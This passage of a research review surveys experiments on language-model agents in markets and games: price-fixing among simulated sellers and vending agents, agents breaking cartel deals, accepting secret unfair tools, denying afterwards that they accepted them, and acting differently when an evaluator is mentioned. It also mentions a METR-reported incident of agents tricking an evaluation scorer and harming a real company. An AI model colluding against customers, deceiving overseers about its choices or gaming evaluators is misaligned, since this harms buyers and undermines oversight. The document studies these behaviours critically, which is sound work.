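The main sessions used GPT-4.1. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, the sellers' total profit divided by their average margin. Five sellers could sell at most 150 lots.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and a regulator | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
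| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, regulator and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers tried to coordinate more often when they could send messages, according to another language model that scored their reasoning. The effect on prices is less certain, because each condition had only ten sessions and the 95 per cent intervals for the average trade price overlap. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from 80 to 100 dollars can balance supply and demand, and a price of 90 splits the gains equally. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless describe prices above 90 as higher than competitive.

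The fall in trade may have hurt buyers more than the higher price did. By the same rough estimate, messages reduced buyers' combined gains from about $980 to about $410, and sellers also earned less. Buyers in this market were not strictly outsiders, because they could refuse to trade, and their refusals made the sellers' coordination unprofitable.

Outside pressure had a clearer effect. Prices jumped to about 96 dollars when the chief executive sent each seller a message saying that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if its margins were unhealthy. But that message directly rewarded high prices, so a seller could have raised its price without cooperating. The regulator's warning that colluding sellers would lose their licences lowered prices, but had almost no effect when sellers also received the chief executive's message. After the regulator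 detected collusion, it limited messages to five characters, and some sellers kept signalling with symbols such as a downward arrow.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that trades averaged $91.44 when all sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 in mixed groups. The intervals for these averages also overlap. The mixed groups had the highest average profit.

A more informal study by Mazur, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models from around mid-2025 in auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The prompt told agents to maximise profit and stated that risk checks were outside their responsibilities. Agents also had an optional chat channel. The prompt didn't suggest a use for it, but sellers often used it to propose minimum prices or take turns winning.

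OpenAI's o3 read the game logs and scored each agent out of ten for illegal conduct. Grok 4 scored at least seven in 75 per cent of its games, o3 itself in 51 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and GPT-4o in 23 per cent. Mazur reports no human check of these scores, and most of the examples in the write-up are games that scored nine or ten. Some of those examples are doubtful. When Mazur blocked messages between sellers, o3 gave Claude Opus 4 a nine for repeatedly agreeing a price with a buyer, which is ordinary bargaining in most markets. The study shows that many models will propose a cartel without a hint from the prompt, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how often they do so.

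### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Usually four agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They start with 500 dollars, buy stock, set prices and compete for the same customers, and they can email each other. Each agent's score is its own profit.

Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails from 20 of these runs, which involved 13 models. They found nothing in the available instructions that told agents either to collude and deceive or to avoid doing so. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to join other sellers in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

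Overall, 12.6 per cent of emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. False claims were the largest category, so the rate of collusion alone was lower. The odds of an agent sending such an email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when it was running out of stock. Models that earned more were not more likely to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and judges from two other model families gave similar overall results.

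These figures cannot be compared with those from the pricing experiments. Li and colleagues counted a proposal to fix prices as collusion even if nobody followed it, and never counted a price that an agent raised on its own. They would have counted no collusion among the GPT-4 sellers, which sent no messages.

Newer models differ in whether they start cartels, join them or refuse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, and its emails were more than twice as likely to concern coordination.

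These agents don't always keep their agreements. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals paid $1.50 for each drink. Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14. This cheated its partners but saved its customers only a cent compared with the agreed price. The Bonn experimenters had this situation in mind when they let a single cooperator harm the outsider.

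According to TechFeed, a technology news site, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5 in that test, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These breaches are evidence of how loyal sellers are to each other, but not of concern for buyers, because an agent that undercuts a cartel also gains sales.

### What high prices show about motive

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether language models are indifferent to buyers, because each experiment gave the agents a profit goal. A similar instruction pushed some models towards defection in the prisoner's dilemmas of Pal and colleagues. In a repeated market, sellers can earn more by holding back from competing, so the same goal can push them towards collusion. Since the prices come from agents acting for an employer who wants profit, we can't tell from them how an agent would weigh the buyers' loss if the choice were its own.

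An agent can charge monopoly prices even if it fully understands the buyers' loss and gives it some weight. Suppose a seller in the two-price market gives the buyers' loss a weight w. At w = 0.3, the weighted loss (0.3 × 39 = 11.7) exceeds her gain of about 11 from mutual high prices, so she has no reason to cooperate with the other seller. At w = 0.2, the threshold for lasting cooperation rises from 0.21 to 0.69, but two such sellers could still keep prices high in a long game.

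The agent may not have thought about that loss. Fish and colleagues list costs, prices, sales and profits among the prompt components, but no description of buyers. In the metal auctions, buyers were companies with their own negotiators, and the vending customers were simulated demand.

Some high prices may not reflect cooperation either. GPT-4 sellers that charged more than the monopoly price lost profit and hurt buyers, which looks more like a mistake than a successful cartel. In Arslan and colleagues' market, sellers that picked prices at random from the available list earned 38 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, while GPT-5.2 earned 43 per cent. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.2 was not restricted to that list, but it shows that profits above the competitive level are weak evidence of a strategy, let alone a motive.

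The vending agents' reasoning is more informative because some of it describes collusion as wrong. Fable 5 wrote that fixing prices was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", so ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation for this model. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was risky and probably against the rules, and quotes the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 as putting "ethics and integrity" ahead of the gains from collusion. None of these passages mentions what customers would lose, so the refusals are not evidence of concern for buyers.

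The agents also had reason to believe that the customers were not real. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway", which was true. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models separate tests from real work as reliably as people separate video games from real life. Carelessness towards simulated customers is therefore a reason to worry about how a model would treat real ones, but it does not measure that treatment.

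An experimenter who wanted to measure concern for buyers would have to change the buyers' loss while keeping the sellers' profits the same. In the two-seller market, one prompt could state that buyers lose 39 whenever both sellers charge 1.92, and another could state that a fund fully compensates buyers for this loss. If agents charged less only under the first prompt, concern for buyers would be a plausible reason. The experimenter should also run both prompts without the instruction to put profit first. None of the market studies described here made this comparison, although other researchers have told agents explicitly that an available advantage is unfair.

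## Agents told that their gain is unfair or harmful, 2025 and 2026

A seller that sees only costs, prices and profits may never consider what buyers lose. Two studies rule out that explanation for harmful choices by telling agents in the prompt that their gain is unfair or harmful. Neither study reproduces a cartel exactly. In one, the choice that spares outsiders also benefits the other player, so an agent can protect outsiders without letting down a partner. In the other, two agents gain together at others' expense, but those who lose are rival players rather than buyers.

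### Three business dilemmas

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games. The agent plays a businessman named John, and the other player is Kate. The games have a neutral version and three versions with a moral context.

| Context | Moral option | Tempting option | Who loses from the tempting option |
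|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual Reporting | Report true earnings to a joint venture, as a signed contract requires | Report less or nothing | Kate, the business partner |
| Privacy Protection | Respect users' privacy when training a language model | Use private chats and scraped emails, or underpay a privacy fund | Users, who are outsiders, and Kate, a rival |
| Green Production | Make a household cleaner environmentally safe | Use a cheaper, harmful formula, or underpay for refining | People exposed to the pollution, who are outsiders, and Kate, a rival |

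The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs in all three contexts. In a month with 88 customers or units of earnings, John and Kate get 44 each if both choose the moral option. If only one chooses the tempting option, that player gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both choose the tempting option, the total falls to 60 and each gets 30. By choosing the moral option, John therefore gets 22 less if Kate also chooses it and 8 less if she doesn't.

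In the public goods version, each player learns how much she ought to pay into a pool and then decides how much to pay. Each gets back the average of the two payments. If John pays 93 and Kate pays nothing, both receive 46.5, so John loses the 46.5 that Kate gains. Unlike an ordinary public goods game, this one creates no joint gain, and Backmann and colleagues call it a degenerate case. In the privacy and green contexts, the payments protect outsiders. John has to give up points to protect them, whereas insiders in Bonn and Düsseldorf could spare the outsider by choosing the move that also earned them more.

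Nine models, most from late 2024 and early 2025, played against a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the games, a player whose payoff fell below 20 in any month went bankrupt and the game ended. The prompts gave the agents no goal. The researchers ran each combination of game, context, opponent and bankruptcy rule five times.

### How often the models acted morally

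The score below is the share of rounds in which a model chose the moral option or, in the public goods version, the share of the required amount that it paid.

| Model | Neutral version | Average of the three moral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
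| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model behaved better in the moral contexts, but none did so consistently. The two lowest-scoring models were reasoning models, although DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, scored only a little higher than DeepSeek-R1.

Averaging the published scores across all nine models, with and without the bankruptcy rule, shows how much depended on the game and on Kate.

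| Context | Prisoner's dilemma, Kate cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, Kate defects | Public goods, Kate cooperates | Public goods, Kate defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15% | 12% | 34% | 5% |
| Contractual Reporting | 40% | 11% | 96% | 61% |
| Green Production | 25% | 24% | 64% | 44% |
| Privacy Protection | 17% | 21% | 58% | 36% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, harm to users' privacy made little difference to the models' choices. They chose the moral option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the neutral version. In the public goods game, the figures were 47 and 20 per cent.

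Backmann and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap between the games. The public goods version allows partial payments, which count towards the score. The prisoner's dilemma also has to list the immoral option and its payoff, which may make it look legitimate. The gap may also arise because the public goods prompts name a required amount, so that paying it looks like following an instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the contract prompts state the same duty in both games and the gap is just as wide with those prompts.

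The threat of bankruptcy lowered the average score in the moral contexts from 47 to 36 per cent. The average for o3-mini fell most, from 62 to 32 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 66 to 46 per cent, but its drop was much larger in the privacy dilemma with a cooperating rival. There it respected privacy in every round when bankruptcy was impossible and in 1.7 per cent of rounds when it was possible. A company whose rival also respects privacy gets half of the market, so it would go bankrupt only with fewer than 40 customers. Claude may have been guarding against the possibility that its rival would stop respecting privacy, but the rival never did.

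### Harm to a co-player and harm to an outsider

On average, the models behaved best in the contract context, where only the other player loses. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because Kate is a partner there and a competitor in the other two contexts. The ranking reverses in the prisoner's dilemma when Kate defects. Moral choices in the contract context drop from 40 to 11 per cent, no better than in the neutral version, while those in the green and privacy contexts hardly change. The average ranking therefore may not mean that models care less about outsiders than about co-players.

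This is clearest in GPT-4o. When Kate defected, it chose the moral option in about 9 per cent of rounds in the neutral version, where she was a business partner, and in about 61 per cent in each of the two contexts with outsiders. It alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the neutral version and those two contexts when Kate defects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, mostly stopped respecting privacy once its rival stopped.

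Concern for outsiders could explain GPT-4o's pattern, because polluting in response to a rival's pollution hurts people who did nothing, while cheating a partner who cheats you hurts only that partner. But GPT-4o may instead be avoiding a scandal. In the privacy and green dilemmas, journalists and watchdogs expose the companies if both do wrong in the same month, so an agent facing a dishonest rival can prevent exposure by behaving well. The contract prompt includes no such threat.

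The results with a cooperating Kate are even harder to interpret. The prompt doesn't state that she is a program that never reacts, so an agent may behave well to keep her cooperating. The moral option also always helps her, so even a score of 100 per cent wouldn't show whether a model would join a partner's price agreement or break with it.

### An advantage that the offer calls unfair

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restored the conflict between an agent's partner and its rivals. Their main setting was Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing card game. They offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or private strategy hints to share with that player. The offer included the sentence "This tool is unfair to other players." The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool took effect only if its chosen partner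 also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of these offers. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer in five ways. The neutral version kept the access private and exclusive but removed the references to unfairness and to fighting other players. Another version removed only the statement that the game's designer was providing the tool, and a third only the word "unfair". The last two raised ethical concerns, and one of them also warned about penalties. Each cell gives the percentage of offers that the model accepted, first for the channel and then for the hints.

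| Model | Baseline: secret and unfair | Neutral | No designer | No "unfair" | Ethical concerns | Concerns and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 83 | 42 / 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 | 51 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 | 33 / 35 |
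| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 19 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
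| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

These figures measure willingness to collude, which often did not lead to an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's hint offers produced one.

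The losers were the other players, who also made moves and competed for the same points, so they were more like the rival team in the Amsterdam experiments than like passive outsiders. A player might also think that secret alliances belong in a bluffing game, especially when the designer offers one. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer, but they didn't test people, so we don't know how many would have refused.

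METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI agents under test harmed a real outside company in an attack they coordinated over several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that the agents were trying to trick the scorer of an evaluation. The incident was therefore not a payoff game, in which agents choose between set moves with stated payoffs.

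### What the controls show

Zeng and Rudzicz also offered strategy tools that every player could use on equal terms, to check whether models that refused unfair tools were refusing tools in general. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted the fair tools, so it did distinguish between the two kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well. The other ten models accepted the fair tools at least 95 per cent of the time.

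Zeng and Rudzicz ran a second control to check whether the models would accept any tool described in neutral words. They gave the fair tools the same neutral wording as the secret ones. Qwen2.5-72B refused both fair tools every time, and Claude accepted one of them in 37 per cent of offers and the other in none. Both models had accepted the secret tools more often, so neutral wording alone was not enough to make them accept a tool. But Qwen's refusals are odd, because it had always accepted the fair tools under other wording, and they make it hard to attribute any of its answers to a stable view of fairness.

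The game's rules also told the agents to maximise survival and points, much as the pricing experiments told sellers to put profit first. Without that instruction, the eight open models answered as before, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted everything and Claude still refused. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 24 per cent of the hints and 68 per cent of the channels. The instruction therefore explains some of the acceptance by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but little of it by the other models.

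Newer models are more selective, but whether they accept an offer still depends on the wording. This table gives acceptance rates, again for the channel and then for the hints, with 50 offers per cell.

| Model | Offer called unfair | Neutral offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 68 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

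Mentioning an observer also changed some answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 68 per cent to 36 per cent when the prompt added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see the decision.

### How much the wording matters

The two studies seem to differ on how much wording affects agents' behavior. Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 play two of their games with three paraphrased prompts each, and scores changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. Zeng and Rudzicz changed the wording, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting the channel to always accepting it.

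This is partly because the paraphrases kept the moral content, while the neutral offers removed it. The paraphrase test was also easy to pass. In one of the two games, both models had scored 100 per cent with the original prompt. In the other, the privacy dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 had scored 1.7 per cent and GPT-4o 75 per cent, so only GPT-4o's score in that game had much room to move both up and down.

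Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that refusal depends more on alarming words in the offer than on what the tool does. That is plausible, but a player also learns from the word "unfair" that the tool breaks with what others expect, which she would otherwise have to work out for herself. A player who accepts a neutral offer may therefore have failed to see the harm. The pricing experiments are ambiguous in the same way.

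Seven of the ten models that had accepted a tool described as unfair took it no more than 16 per cent of the time when the offer raised ethical concerns. They had already been willing to act unfairly, and they presumably learned little more from the concerns about what rivals would lose, so the change looks more like a response to a warning than a new judgement of the harm.

When the ethical concerns are raised also seems to matter. In another test, the researchers offered the channel ten times in one conversation, with a stronger moral argument each time. One argument was that other players' scores had dropped by more than 80 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted all ten offers, and GPT-4.1 still accepted the last one in 40 per cent of conversations. All three had almost always refused the channel when the first offer raised ethical concerns. Accepting once may have made them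 more likely to accept again, although the arguments were also worded differently.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

Backmann and colleagues print two responses in full. In the privacy dilemma, GPT-4o compares its profits in all four outcomes and violates privacy "to maximize potential profit", a goal that nobody had given it, without mentioning what users would lose. In the contract context, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports its earnings truthfully even though it expects this to bankrupt it. The reason it gives is its promise ("I am bound by my commitment to report honestly") rather than Kate's loss. In both cases the choice fits the reasoning, but two selected examples aren't enough to tell how often that happens.

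Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations each from GPT-4.1, which accepted the unfair tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused them. The unfairness was acknowledged in 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's explanations and 87.5 per cent of Claude's. All of GPT-4.1's explanations gave winning or survival as a reason. This is consistent with GPT-4.1 mostly refusing the hints once the instruction to maximise points was removed, but not with its continuing to accept the channel.

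In all 40 explanations, Claude appealed to fairness or the integrity of the game, and in 11 it said that it would rather lose than win unfairly. If fairness had decided its choices, Claude would have accepted the tools that were open to everyone and refused the private channel however the offer described it. It did the opposite in both cases. The explanations may still be partly true of how Claude treats offers that contain the word "unfair", but they don't predict what it does when that word is missing.

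Models don't always report their choices accurately either. After the four newer models accepted a neutral offer, the researchers asked whether they had accepted a tool. When an observer would see only the answer and not the record, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, and GPT-5.5 denied accepting the channel in 7 of 15 cases even though there was no penalty for admitting it. Claude Opus 5 never denied it.

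Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools in most such cases, so its denials are poor evidence that it regarded the secret ones as wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol denied accepting a tool only when it was secret, which would make sense if they treated the secret tools as something to hide. But they had accepted a fair tool only 13 times between them, and they could have hidden a choice without feeling guilty about it.

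## Guilt and other motives in language models, 2024 to 2026

GPT-5.5 denied having accepted tools only when the tools were secret, as a person with a guilty conscience might. Saying that a model acts out of guilt can mean that its choices fit a formula with a guilt term, that a state inside the model works as guilt does in people and causes the choices, or that the model feels guilty.

An experimenter can show that choices fit a formula that includes guilt by varying the payoffs, estimating the weight on guilt, and checking that the formula predicts new choices better than formulas without guilt do. Behaviour in games is direct evidence only of this fit. Researchers who want to show that an internal state causes the choices have to find a pattern of activity that appears when the model has done harm, then strengthen or suppress it and see whether the choices change while the prompt stays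 the same. Evidence that the model feels guilt also requires a defensible theory of which systems have experiences. A model's statement that it feels guilty is weak evidence, because the model learned to write from people who describe their guilt.

Guilt can affect an agent's choices even if we don't assume the agent feels it. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes a 2025 simulation by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues, in which 900 very simple software agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some followed a guilt rule, under which they lost points after defecting until they cooperated again. One version applied the penalty only if the partner also lost points for defecting, so that others could not exploit the agents following it. Agents could copy neighbours who scored well. In many settings, particularly where the penalty was small, this version became dominant and most interactions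 became cooperative.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a guilt penalty of more than 2 points makes defecting against a cooperator worth less than cooperating. This kind of guilt protects the partner, so two sellers subject to the penalty would find it easier to keep prices high, which would harm their buyers. Guilt in a language model could therefore strengthen collusion if it concerns harm to the partner, or weaken it if it concerns harm to buyers.

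### Estimating guilt from choices

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), an early attempt to measure such motives, fitted the two-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity formula to language models. It calls the dislike of being behind (α) "envy" and the dislike of being ahead (β) "guilt". The models played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Six of nine models could work out the payoffs reliably enough for the analysis. The paper reports more guilt and less envy in the models than in people, although Llama 2 13B rejected every offer and so had an extremely high envy score.

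"Guilt" is a misleading name for β. The formula subtracts the same amount from the utility of a player who is ahead whether she took the money or won it in a lottery. The β term subtracts nothing when a player hurts someone who remains richer than she is. A model with a high β could therefore join a cartel against wealthier buyers without the β term lowering its utility.

Offers in the ultimatum game are also a poor way to estimate β, the dislike of being ahead. If the responder were sure to accept, a proposer with a β above 0.5 would offer half and one with a lower β would offer nothing. But a selfish proposer who expects the responder to reject anything less than half will offer half too. Removing the responder's right to reject would separate fear of rejection from a dislike of being ahead.

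The formula printed in the appendix is another problem, because it sets β at 1 minus the share offered. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62 per cent on average and GPT-4 offered 46 per cent, which gives them β values of 0.38 and 0.54, so the more generous model is scored as less guilty. If the researchers used the formula as printed, we can learn little about guilt from their result. The result for envy is more reliable, because a responder who turns money down cannot be acting out of fear of rejection.

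A later study avoids some of these problems. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 18 games 50 times each and compared its choices with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment. Six of the games were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. When the first player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When the first player had defected, both rarely cooperated.

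The fitted β was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. A second player facing a cooperator gets R if she cooperates. If she defects she gets T, which puts her T − S ahead. Leaving the other terms aside, she cooperates if

β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S).

Across the six games this threshold runs from 0.08 to 0.56. People's cooperation fell from 50 per cent in the game with the lowest threshold to 15 per cent in the game with the highest. GPT-4o cooperated at least 90 per cent of the time in every game, so its choices show only that its β, if it has one, is above 0.56. A fixed rule of cooperating with cooperators would fit these choices equally well, and Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be following a rule like this. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to raise the temptation until the model stopped cooperating.

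### Training a motive into a model

Lu and colleagues also tried to put motives into GPT-4o by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. They wrote 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas for each of two versions of the model. Each example had different payoffs and came with step-by-step reasoning that ended in the best choice for the intended motive. One version learned to consider only its own payoff. The other learned to maximise

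U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy),

with κ set at 0.5. The researchers call this preference moral, or Kantian, because the player asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Neither formula contains a guilt term.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after a cooperative move | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
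| Fitted guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Fitted Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Average price, profit-first prompt | – | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Average price, prompt that mentions undercutting | – | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The training worked in the game used for training. Yet the fitted formula gives both versions a guilt score above zero, and the model trained to be selfish scores about the same as people. Its score comes from its behaviour in other games. In a trust game, it could leave both players with 60 points or take 90 and leave the other player with 10, and it shared 66 per cent of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could leave both with 65 or take 90 and leave the other with 10, and it never shared, although sharing meant giving up fewer points. A player who dislikes being ahead would not behave this way. The guilt parameter is an average over inconsistent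 choices, and Lu and colleagues say that their parameters have no direct psychological meaning.

The researchers then had the models set prices in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Both kinds of training lowered prices, and moral training lowered them more. But with the profit-first prompt, selfish training alone lowered prices more than half as much as moral training did. Each condition also had only three runs.

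The moral version charged low prices, but concern for buyers is not part of the formula it learned. Suppose that sellers can charge only 1.47 or 1.92 and follow that formula for a single period. The high price is worth about 4 more to a seller than the low one if her rival charges 1.92, and still slightly more if her rival charges 1.47. The formula has her consider what would happen if her rival matched her price, and both sellers earn more when both charge the high price, as in a cartel. Lu and colleagues describe the low prices as consistent with a Kantian preference, but that is true only if the "everyone" in the Kantian rule includes the buyers. Something else in the training probably lowered the prices.

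A test about self-driving cars gave similarly mixed results. The self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 out of 100 when the passenger was a family member and 87.5 when the passenger was a coworker. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases. These ratings fit the intended motives, but the self-interested version also gave 0 to a car that always protects its passengers, which a buyer worried about her family should want. Training can change later choices, but the name of the motive in the training data does not reliably predict what the model will do elsewhere.

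### Reported emotions and costly punishment

Researchers can ask a model how it feels and test whether the answer predicts what it does, instead of inferring a motive from payoffs. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this with anger at unfairness rather than guilt. An observer watched one player split 30 points with another, from an equal 15 each to 20 for the divider and 10 for the other player. The observer had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before and after deciding, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense the feeling was, on scales from −100 to 100. Four models played as 4,068 agents, and 1,017 people played the same game.

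The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped at a split of 16 to 14 and stayed high for more unequal splits, while people punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. Among unfair splits, worse reported feelings correlated with more punishment. After controlling for cost, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

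These correlations are weaker evidence of emotion than their size suggests. Each agent received a description of a human participant, including a score for sensitivity to injustice. An agent told that it is very sensitive to injustice may report worse feelings and punish more because it is playing that role. Models also lose no real money when they punish. Punishing cost people very little, since a point was worth only 0.01 yuan, but they still responded to the price more than the models did.

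Liu and colleagues' main evidence for a causal effect is that the models punished more when the prompt asked about feelings. The increase was larger than in people for three of the four models. They conclude that the models use emotion-like states in their decisions. That is possible, but once a model has written a rating of −70, the number is part of its input for the decision, and punishing is the response consistent with it. The question also suggests that feelings matter to the decision. People punished more after rating their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same grid, so using the grid does not by itself explain the effect in people.

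An experimenter could replace the model's rating with a different number before the model decides. If the model's choice followed the replacement, the written number would be causing the choice. Liu and colleagues recommend looking for emotion-related activity inside the models, which is the kind of evidence a claim about internal causes needs.

A partner's facial expressions can also affect how often a model cooperates. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner and saw a picture of its face after each round. A cooperative partner looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. A competitive partner did the reverse. Three older models without extended reasoning cooperated about 55 per cent of the time with the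 cooperative partner and 44 per cent with the competitive one.

The faces had no overall effect on three newer reasoning models, and only Gemini 3 responded to them clearly. The partner's behaviour mattered far more. The reasoning models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an exploitative one. The researchers suggest that these models still use facial expressions when other signals conflict. The two groups also differ in training and size, so reasoning may not have caused the difference.

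The faces show the partner's emotions, so they are not evidence of guilt in the model. The last round is more informative, because cooperating then brings no future gain. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, which suggests that its earlier cooperation was aimed at future gains. Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round, which would fit either guilt about letting down a generous partner or a simple habit of returning cooperation. In an earlier round of one game, Claude wrote that cooperating after it had exploited its partner "signals remorse" and would help establish a mutually beneficial pattern. De Melo and colleagues warn that such explanations may not describe how the model reached its choice.

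### Apologies and compensation

People who feel guilty often try to make amends. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether models do the same after a prisoner's dilemma. They paired each model with a copy of itself and told both players what each had supposedly just done. Each player could then apologise, and after both had seen any apologies, they chose again whether to cooperate.

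GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised when they had defected and rarely when they had not, as one would expect if they felt guilt. Mistral Large 3, given no earlier history, apologised every time it had exploited its partner and every time its partner had exploited it. In a later experiment it used the same sentence in both situations: "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." When its partner had exploited it, it had nothing to regret except trusting its partner. It then defected all 30 times in that experiment. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock told Science News that a chatbot loses almost nothing by saying sorry.

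In that experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues also let an apologising model take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases in which the model had defected against a cooperator, leaving itself with no penalty points and its partner with 10.

| Model | Offered compensation | Average points, when offered | Then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
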